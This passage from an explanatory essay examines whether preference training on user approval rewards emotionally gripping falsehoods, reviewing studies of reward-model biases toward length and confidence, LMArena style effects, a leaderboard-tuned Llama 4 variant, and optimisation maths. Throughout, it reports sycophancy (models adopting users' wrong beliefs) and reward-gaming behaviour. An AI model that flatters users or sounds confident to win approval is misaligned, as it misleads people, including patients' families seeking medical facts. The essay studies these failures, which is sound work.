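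Shekar and colleagues' results differed by measure. Participants found the accurate GPT-3 answers more trustworthy and satisfactory than the doctors' answers, but were not significantly more willing to follow them. Willingness also leaned towards the GPT-3 answers, and a larger experiment might have confirmed the difference. Participants were also stating intentions about an imagined illness, and someone who had to pay for a treatment or explain it to their family might be more cautious.

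The son might likewise press thumbs-down on the honest answer about the cleanse because it upset him, but still believe it and ring the oncology team. Or he might press thumbs-up on the false answer about the fuel and the fire because it was kind, but never start the cleanse. His father would be unharmed either way, but both ratings would train the model towards the false answer, and the next person to get it might follow it.

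What people do after using a chatbot therefore doesn't show whether training on user approval rewards falsehoods. It would be reassuring about the immediate danger if people rarely followed a chatbot's bad advice, but the training could still reward falsehoods. People could also often make poor decisions after using a chatbot for reasons unrelated to that training.

### When the conversation goes wrong

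*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that found poor decisions of this kind. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

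When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

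Much of the difference arose because people didn't tell the models enough. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message left out necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model", Bean told NPR's Katia Riddle (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Bean described two people with the same scenario, a dangerous bleed. The one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" got advice to go to hospital, while the other left that phrase out and got advice to stay at home.

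In their final answers, participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

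Only that last comparison bears on the second premise, because it suggests that people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. The rest is a failure of communication, and Bean and colleagues describe it in much the same way. They did not vary how gripping the answers were or ask whether people chose the wrong suggestions because of their style. When asked to justify a choice, one participant mentioned that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but one remark is little evidence of a pattern.

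The three models are also far behind those available now, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. OpenAI told NPR that it had since corrected some of the problems. A newer model might ask better questions and give fewer wrong suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too.

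Some participants handled the model's mistakes well despite having no medical expertise. A few steered the conversation away from an error, and one apparently withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later. But this test depends on having a fact that the model hasn't been given, and someone asking whether a treatment works usually has no such fact.

### Errors that no rating can punish

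Raters can mark an answer down for a falsehood only if they notice it or at least suspect that something is wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the effect on the reward model. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a falsehood lowers an answer's reward by 1.0 for anyone who notices it, and that two answers differ only in that one is false.

| Readers who notice | False answer wins | Penalty the reward model learns |
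|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 3 | 42% | 0.31 |
| 8 in 100 | 48% | 0.07 |
| None | 50% | 0 |

The 0.07 penalty in the third row roughly matches the gap in validity that Shekar and colleagues found between good and bad GPT-3 answers. A trait that added 0.24, about the most that any single feature added in the real comparisons Sharma and colleagues analysed, would be more than three times as large as that penalty. Hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the penalty more precisely.

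Annotators may be better at noticing false answers than Shekar and colleagues' participants, because annotators usually compare two answers. Those participants rated answers one at a time, which is closer to what a user does when pressing a thumbs-up button. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions, crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but they could see both answers, and if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Comparing answers doesn't help when both contain the same mistake, which can easily happen if both come from the same model.

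Expert raters help because they notice more falsehoods. If nine in ten of them caught the falsehood, the penalty would recover to about 0.89. They can also penalise errors that hardly any lay reader would suspect, such as the one about lung surgery.

But experts don't always agree, and their ratings depend on more than the text. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors'. The six who did not know saw no significant difference. The two groups were small and made up of different people, so the label may not fully explain why their ratings differed. Still, the result suggests that experts, too, should rate answers without knowing who wrote them. Paying physicians to compare answers also improves only annotator feedback. If a company also trains on thumbs-up ratings, it still relies on users like the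 son to judge answers like the one about the cleanse.

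## What reward models learn to score highly

The third premise is that reward models learn people's preference for gripping answers. The evidence is strongest for confidence, as leading public reward models often score a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged right one. The best-known bias, towards long answers, has partly reversed in newer models. Results on emotional tone are conflicting, and direct evidence on vivid imagery is missing.

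### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers measure a style bias by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its content the same, then comparing the two versions' scores. For the son's question about the cleanse, they might score "A cleanse will not shrink the tumour" with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. If the plain version scored 2.1 and the hedged one 1.6, the reward gap would be 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people choose the plain version 62 per cent of the time. Researchers repeat this for hundreds of answers and usually report how often the altered version scores higher. That share shows the direction of a bias but is a poor measure of its size, since a model that always added 0.01 for a bulleted list would favour lists 100 per cent of the time.

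Changing only one feature of an answer is difficult because a language model normally does the rewriting, and it may also tidy the prose or correct a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote every answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any general polish from the rewriting appeared in both.

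Researchers also have to separate bias from ignorance. A reward model that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error but may not be biased. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, therefore measure bias only on pairs that a model ranked correctly before they added the feature being tested. If the model ranks 0.9 above 0.11 but changes its verdict when the wrong answer begins with "Undoubtedly", the added word caused the change. They test both reward models and LLM judges, which are chatbots prompted to compare or grade answers. Developers use LLM judges to rank models and sometimes to supply rewards.

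### Length, and the correction that overshot

In 2023, response length seemed to explain much of what preference-based training did. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the correlation between reward and length in three reward models. It was 0.72 for a model trained on people's comparisons of answers to general questions (the WebGPT dataset), 0.55 for one trained on upvotes on technical forums, and 0.67 for one trained on machine-made preferences between replies in a conversation.

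The researchers then trained language models against these rewards and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers, by comparing rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, about 2 per cent, did not come from length. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The share of the gain that did not come from length was 27 per cent for the conversations and 53 per cent for the technical questions.

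The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent after training on the real reward model. On the conversations, the formula did slightly better than the reward model. The judges were language models and may have liked long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, they liked the longest of eight answers from the starting model no better than an ordinary one, even though it was longer than the length-trained model's answers. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well.

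Singhal and colleagues removed the length bias from the WebGPT comparisons by balancing them so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The new reward model's scores no longer correlated with length, but it predicted only 52.6 per cent of people's choices, down from 61.5 per cent. Random guessing would get about 50 per cent right, so the original model had learned little from those comparisons besides length.

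An audit of five public reward models shows that developers have since worked on the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, and four recent ones at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They used school maths problems, where they could pad a correct solution without making it wrong. Each model chose between an incorrect solution and a correct one, and the correct one was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480).

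| | Chose the correct solution when it was concise | Chose it when it was padded |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 84% |
| Four recent models | 75–85% | 56–71% |

The older model had the well-known bias toward longer answers. The recent ones penalized padding so heavily that they more often preferred a wrong solution. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. On a broader benchmark, the recent models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, though those answers may have been better.

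*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar growth in length when developers score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of relying on human preferences. It cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2 per cent of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include. A longer answer can include more of them.

### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

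Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' judgments with people's on five features of answers, using 100 questions for each: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the paired answers, and three LLM judges chose between them. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

The reward models chose the version formatted as a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. In one sample answer about exercise, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Across all five features, models and people disagreed in 39.4 per cent of cases, though some disagreement is inevitable because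 people also disagree with one another.

People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models favoured it no more than people did. The LLM judges, however, chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with an LLM judge to avoid people's bias towards flattery might therefore make the problem worse.

The researchers examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train the reward models, looking for the source of the models' scoring patterns. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent, which corresponds to a reward gap of just 0.18. Even that slight advantage may have come from thoroughness rather than jargon, since answers full of technical terms may also be more thorough. When the researchers changed only the jargon, people liked it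 less than the training data suggested, but the reward models still rewarded it. On average, the five features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

Reward models can therefore learn preferences that people don't have. Fein and colleagues found another example in all five of their models, which gave slightly higher or lower rewards to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. This makes the third premise harder to assess, because we can't infer what a reward model will score highly from evidence about what people like. Better-informed raters also wouldn't solve the whole problem if the reward model can still learn to reward a feature that accompanies good answers but isn't why people chose them.

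Reward models' preference for vague answers even counts against the claim that training on user approval rewards gripping falsehoods. A vague answer makes many broad claims with few specifics, so it is nearly the opposite of the fuel-and-fire answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, vague answers and gripping falsehoods could benefit from the same weakness in raters.

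### Confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects which answers reward models prefer. They took pairs of answers from a benchmark, one known to be better than the other, and told the reward models that answers would end with a confidence score from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in having a high or low confidence score, the models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, for both better and worse answers. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer the low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

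Leng and colleagues also trained language models with this kind of reward. The models generally became more accurate but worse calibrated, so their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. A number at the end of an answer is quite different from a confident tone, though, and a reward model might treat "9" partly as a grade someone gave the answer.

Fein and colleagues tested verbal hedging by comparing answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with answers that began "The answer is". A reward model that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones should score a correct answer higher when it is stated directly, since needless doubt is a fault. But it should still score a hedged correct answer above any wrong one. The table shows how often a hedged correct answer scored higher than a direct wrong one.

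| Reward model | School maths | Exam questions | Mixed reasoning | Facts with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 32% | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25% | 31% | 32% | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47% | 56% | 47% | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35% | 57% | 39% | 78% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27% | 46% | 43% | 67% |

In 15 of the 20 cases, the hedged correct answer lost to the direct wrong one more often than it won. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the leaderboard at the time, preferred the direct wrong answer in nearly three-quarters of the maths comparisons. Hedging doesn't explain all of these losses, because the models also made mistakes when neither answer was hedged. But hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average.

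When both answers were wrong in the same way, hedging nearly always lowered the reward, though it should have raised it. Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged version the higher reward in at most 10 per cent of such pairs. The clearest exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which usually scored the hedged version higher on the factual questions.

The recent reward models' scores depend to some extent on whether confidence is justified. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the models favoured high confidence more on questions they could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model, between 0.07 and 0.27 for the other recent ones, and almost zero for the older one. This link is weak, but training directly on a reward without it would be worse.

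All these questions had a known answer, and the hedge was a stock phrase that added no information. In health advice, though, the correct answer is often uncertain. An assistant can tell the son flatly that a cleanse will not shrink the tumour, but if he asks whether a new drug will give his father another year, any honest answer has to be uncertain. A reward model that penalises "I'm not sure" puts that answer at a disadvantage against a confident, made-up one. It might penalise a more informative hedge less, such as "this works for about one patient in five", but Fein and colleagues did not test one.

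### Emotional tone

Two tests of emotional tone gave opposite results. The first comes from Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant, to predict when users would give a message a "love" reaction. The answers it scored highest often contained "emotionally rich, empathetic language", and many were goodbyes. One told the user to "keep shining your light". The model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so the researchers considered it useful only for improving tone or style.

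This comes close to fitting the charge, since the model was trained on user feedback, scored emotional language highly and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. But the researchers did not vary the tone of an answer while keeping its content fixed, so the model may partly have learned that people send hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, when farewells tend to be warm. Its weakness on facts means it would fail to penalize a moving falsehood, but the findings don't show that it scored falsehoods higher than equally moving truths.

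Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied tone under controlled conditions in *EVALUESTEER*. They had GPT-4o write opposing answers to 24 questions about people's values, such as whether family is important, and rewrite each answer in 16 styles, including warm and cold ones. Two trained reward models and four LLM judges then chose between the versions. Without information about the user, the models tended to choose cold, formal answers over warm ones and difficult prose over easy prose.

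The difference may come from the signal each model learned from. Someone who sends a heart is responding to how a message made them feel, while someone comparing two answers for quality may prefer a professional tone. If so, a developer can control whether a reward model scores warm answers higher by choosing which kind of approval to train it on. But results on values questions are weak evidence about frightening medical questions, where a cold answer could seem less professional.

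Ghate and colleagues also tested whether models prefer confident answers, but they report the result inconsistently. In the results section they single out GPT-4.1-Mini as having this preference, while in the discussion they say five of the six models leaned towards confidence. Their result adds little to the findings of Fein and colleagues.

Tests of emotion in LLM judges often add emotional wording that is separate from the claim being made. An example from Zhou and colleagues calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. Both are quite different from telling a son that his father's body knows how to heal, where the emotion comes from the false claim itself.

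Of the traits that have been tested, concreteness is the closest to vividness. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that judge models tend to give more credit to answers with specific details, such as numbers, citations and technical terms. That might raise the score of a gripping falsehood that contains an invented statistic, but it wouldn't obviously raise the score of one that describes a tumour as a fire. It is also hard to reconcile with the reward models' tendency to favour vague answers. The direct test of imagery proposed earlier for human readers would work just as well on a reward model and would cost much less.

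### What happens when the public votes

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Because visitors ask their own questions, the votes are a form of user feedback. The site's ranking has been an important advertisement for AI companies. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate a strength for each chatbot instead of a reward for each answer.

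In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's organisers tried to separate style from content by adding style to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here γ measures how much a style feature affects votes. The organisers estimate it together with the chatbots' strengths, using all the votes. If long answers tend to win regardless of which chatbot wrote them, γ for length rises and chatbots that write long answers lose some of their estimated strength. They measure differences in length relative to the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

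Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient (γ) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such models, a moderately longer answer would win about 56 per cent of votes against an equally strong rival. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes in rank exaggerate the changes in score, because many chatbots have similar scores, and five were tied for sixth before the adjustment.

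The organisers later added emotional tone, using a language model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. According to *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by LMArena, now called Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 per cent of votes. Arena interprets this as a general preference for emotional expression, partly because very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not. It suspects that many of the very negative answers were written for users who had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the organisers controlled for length and formatting, the effects of tone were small, with a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone, about an eighth of the one for length. Much of the raw advantage may therefore have come from other features of cheerful answers, such as their length, or from the chatbots that wrote them.

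A developer can also tune a chatbot for these votes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, but the version on the site was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality".

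The episode suggests that tuning for approval can win many votes, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. The Decoder reported that controlling for style moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain a small part of its lead over the public version. The rest could have come from better answers or from a more engaging manner that the style controls did not measure. None of these rankings measured whether the tuned version said more false things, so they don't show that tuning for approval reduces accuracy.

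### When a preference for style harms accuracy

A style bias doesn't necessarily favour falsehood. An answer may be longer because it explains more, and an expert may sound confident because she knows the subject. In the maths test, the older reward model chose the correct solution 84 per cent of the time when that solution was padded, but did no better than chance when both solutions were of ordinary length. Its high score came from favouring the longer solution, which happened to be the correct one.

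LMSYS makes a similar point about its own ranking. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length may remove some substance along with the style. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids this problem when auditing answers by counting a feature as a fault only if it is unwarranted. It counts confidence against an answer only if the confidence goes beyond what the evidence supports, and length only if the extra words add nothing.

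Fein and colleagues removed a reward model's dislike of hedging by finding the direction in its internal representation that corresponded to hedging and subtracting it. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 percentage points to almost nothing, while average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. The dislike of hedging had apparently contributed very little to recognising good answers, at least on that benchmark.

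The bias towards agreeing with users was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is" followed by the wrong option. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the direction corresponding to agreement did not solve the problem, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Since users often are right, a reward model that ignores agreement loses information about which answers are true. Shapira and colleagues measured the same bias as the share of prompts on which answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

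Experiments that set style against truth don't show how often the two conflict in practice. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, adds phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to wrong answers and "It is possible that" to right ones. This is a good way to expose a bias, but in an ordinary pair of answers, the right one might sound more confident. The available reward models are also an imperfect sample. Fein and colleagues tested small, public models, mostly on questions whose answers a researcher could check. Leading chatbot companies rarely publish their reward models, and they may have corrected some of these faults or introduced others.

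Even a useful association between style and truth can break down during training. Confidence may be a fair sign of knowledge in answers that people or an untuned model write. But a chatbot rewarded for sounding sure can learn to sound sure about everything, and its confidence then no longer helps the reward model judge whether an answer is true.

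## How optimisation turns a small preference into a habit

The fourth premise is that optimisation strengthens a reward model's preference for gripping answers, making gripping falsehoods more common than in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues, in a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, worked out when training makes a trait more common. They studied agreement with the user, but their theorems hold for any trait of an answer, including being a gripping falsehood.

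Mathematically, optimisation can turn a slight preference into a habit, but this makes false answers more common only if the starting model's false answers tend to score higher than its true ones.

### What training does to the odds

If preference-based training strikes the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for distance from the starting model, each answer ends up with this probability:

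new probability = starting probability × exp(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, exp(βr) is e raised to the power βr, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues define β as one divided by the earlier β, which multiplied the penalty, so a large β now means strong optimisation pressure.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as updating beliefs on evidence, with the starting model supplying the prior probabilities and the rewards acting as the evidence. An answer that had no chance at the start still has none afterwards, so this ideal form of training can only change how often the model gives answers it could already have given.

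Suppose 10 per cent of the starting model's answers have some trait that adds 0.24 to the reward, which matches the 56-to-44 preference in Sharma and colleagues' data. If the answers are otherwise alike, training multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(0.24β).

| Optimisation pressure (β) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the trait | 10% | 12% | 27% | 55% | 93% |

At the highest optimisation pressure, a trait that people chose only 56 times in 100 appears in nearly every answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the values of β mean little by themselves.

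Pressure can also build up over several rounds of training. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), if each round starts from the last round's model and penalises distance only from that model, k rounds have the same ideal result as one round with k times the pressure. Four rounds at β = 5 would take the trait from 10 to 93 per cent. The equivalence did not fully hold in the paper's experiments, where repeated rounds gave better answers, by a measure of true quality, than one round with a weaker penalty.

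### Which traits spread

Let g be 1 for answers that have a trait and 0 for answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the trait's share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance among the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with the trait tend to have higher values of exp(βr), and negative if they tend to have lower ones. The trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance, averaged over the prompts in question, is positive.

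*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that biologists use a similar relation, the Price equation, to describe natural selection. A trait spreads through a population if the animals that have it tend to leave more offspring, even if the trait isn't the reason they do. In the same way, a falsehood can spread through a model's answers without anyone rewarding it, if it tends to come with something that people do reward.

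An experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that such traits can be closely linked. The researchers trained a small Llama model on a public reward model and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, even though the researchers had not changed the reward for confidence. The model also got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which counts against the idea that training on a reward model always produces confident errors.

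Under weak pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition becomes simpler:

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. The expression in brackets is the reward gap, and its sign determines whether the trait becomes more or less common. Under strong optimisation pressure, the averages no longer reliably show which will happen, because exp(βr) grows so quickly that a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others.

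The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the model nearly always or nearly never shows the trait. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, a model that endorses a false belief half the time would move to 73 per cent, while one that endorses it 1 per cent of the time would move only to 2.7 per cent. So a model that is already sure of a fact hardly changes when optimisation pressure is moderate. At β = 5, however, the model that started at 1 per cent would move to 60 per cent.

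Finished chatbots fit this prediction fairly well. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models, with reasoning switched off, against a scripted user who pushed a wrong answer for three turns. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of conversations about easily checked facts, some of them clinical, and in 29.7 per cent of conversations about hard logic puzzles. They gave way on 35.5 per cent of the hard puzzles they could not solve unaided, and on 3.5 per cent of those they could.

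In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that certainty gave much less protection. They asked seven models the same questions 50 or 100 times each to see how much the answers varied, then suggested a new wrong option. On diagnosis questions, the models switched to the wrong option 39.6 per cent of the time when their answers had varied, and 29.0 per cent of the time when they had given the same answer every time.

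A likely reason is that p in the formula is the chance of agreeing once the user has stated a belief. A model can give the same answer to a neutral question a hundred times and still have a sizeable chance of switching when a user suggests a different one. Neither experiment compared a model before and after preference-based training, so neither directly tests the prediction about how far training moves it.

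### From people's choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to people's comparisons using only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the probability P that people prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). They then average the log-odds over all such pairs to get their mixed-pair bias statistic.

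If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the reward gap that an ideal reward model would learn. Otherwise, the average and the gap can have opposite signs, and a positive average guarantees a positive gap only when the average is large compared with the reward model's errors.

A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to make the gap positive. Suppose nine in ten of the answers that endorse the cleanse are mild, and each beats an honest answer 60 per cent of the time. The tenth tells the son to cancel his father's chemotherapy, and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Endorsement then wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are

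0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

Endorsing answers have a lower average reward than honest ones because their few large losses outweigh their many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority of wins short of 100%.

This protection is unreliable, though, because the sign of the average determines the outcome only when optimisation pressure is weak. In the same example at β = 1, training would make the model safer in one way by almost eliminating reckless endorsements of the cleanse. But mild endorsements would become more common, and endorsements overall would rise from 50 to 57 per cent of answers.

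Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias may depend on who rates the answers. A rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. The second reason should apply most strongly when the user is the rater, as when the son gives a thumbs-up. They therefore conjecture that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent annotators, though they did not test this.

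### The four answers, before and after training

An invented example, not from Shapira and colleagues, shows how falsehood can spread even when the reward favours truth. In it, each of the four kinds of answer to the question about the tumour earns 0.5 for being true and 1.5 for being gripping, and β = 1. The gripping true answer then earns 2.0 and the plain false one earns nothing.

The table compares two starting models. In both, 30 per cent of answers are false and 30 per cent are gripping. In the first, most of the false answers are gripping. In the second, true and false answers are equally likely to be gripping.

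| Answer | Reward | exp(r) | Linked: before | Linked: after | Independent: before | Independent: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 0.5 | 1.65 | 60% | 36% | 49% | 27% |
| True, gripping | 2.0 | 7.39 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| False, plain | 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 4% | 21% | 7% |
| False, gripping | 1.5 | 4.48 | 20% | 33% | 9% | 14% |
| **All false answers** | | | **30%** | **37%** | **30%** | **21%** |

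Each figure in the "after" columns is the starting share multiplied by exp(r), then divided by the sum of these products for that column. For the gripping false answer in the first model, 0.20 × 4.48 is 0.90. The four products add up to 2.72, and 0.90 / 2.72 is 33 per cent.

The same reward therefore makes the first model less truthful and the second more truthful. In the first, false answers receive an average reward of 1.00 and true ones 0.71, because most of the true answers are plain. In the second, false answers average 0.45 and true ones 0.95. Gripping falsehoods become more common in both models, but in the second, gripping truths increase much faster and false answers become less common overall.

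Whether raters can recognise truth matters just as much. If they cannot, truth adds nothing to the reward, and falsehood in the first model rises to 49 per cent instead of 37, while in the second it stays at exactly 30. The raters' failure to recognise truth removes a reward that would have reduced falsehood, but doesn't create falsehood by itself. To hold falsehood at 30 per cent in the first model, the reward for truth would have to be about 0.80.

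A reward of 1.5 for grip reflects a strong preference, with people choosing the more gripping of two equally true answers 82 per cent of the time. But the result depends only on the product of the reward and the optimisation pressure, β, so rewards one-sixth as large would give the same result if β were six times higher.

Whether training on user approval rewards emotionally gripping falsehoods depends partly on whether the starting model's gripping answers are more often false than its plain ones. There is reason to suspect this for cancer diets, because someone advertising a miracle cure can promise anything, while someone answering honestly has to admit that no such cure works. But a doctor's warning can be vivid too, and Shapira and colleagues did not measure how grip and falsehood are related in any model.

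### Keeping the best of N

Best-of-N optimises a model's output without training the model, by generating N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for this method. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), so a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with U^(N−1) among the starting model's answers.

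With N = 16, an answer that scores above 90 per cent of the others becomes 3.3 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking matters, so winning by 0.01 gives an answer the same advantage as winning by 10. This formula describes the selection exactly, whereas the formula for training assumes that an algorithm has found the ideal result.

Here are the false answers selected from the first model in the invented example, where false answers tend to be more emotionally gripping. When answers tie for first place, one is chosen at random.

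| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth earns 0.5 | 30% | 42% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Truth earns nothing | 30% | 54% | 66% | 67% |

In the first row, falsehood rises and then almost disappears. A choice of four answers often includes a gripping falsehood but no gripping truth, whereas a choice of 64 nearly always includes a gripping truth, which beats all the other answers. Falsehood also rises and then falls in ordinary training, reaching about 38 per cent near β = 1.5 and dropping to 14 per cent at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example of a trait that becomes more common under weak pressure and less common under strong pressure.

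This is a real objection to the fourth premise as it stands, because more pressure doesn't always produce more falsehood. If the reward model consistently scores true answers even slightly higher, other things being equal, and the starting model sometimes writes a gripping true answer, enough pressure will favour that answer. But in the second row, where nobody notices the falsehood, more pressure raises the share of false answers until it reaches two-thirds, which was their share among the gripping answers at the start.

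Both rows could describe the same chatbot on different questions. Many raters would recognise that a cleanse doesn't cure cancer, but few would spot an error like the one GPT-3 made about lung surgery in Shekar and colleagues' study.

### How often the reward favours agreement

To find out how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and thinks it can. For each question, they generated 64 answers by telling the model to support the user's view and 64 by telling it to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

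Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?", and it was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Corrections therefore had the higher average reward on most prompts, and the theory predicts that weak optimisation pressure would make the model more truthful on those prompts.

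The researchers tested this with best-of-N on another model. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts with a positive gap, and less likely to on prompts with a negative gap. Some match between the gaps and these changes was to be expected, because the same reward model supplied the gaps and did the selecting. But the gaps came from answers that a different model had written under instructions, and it was not obvious that they would carry over to answers written without such instructions.

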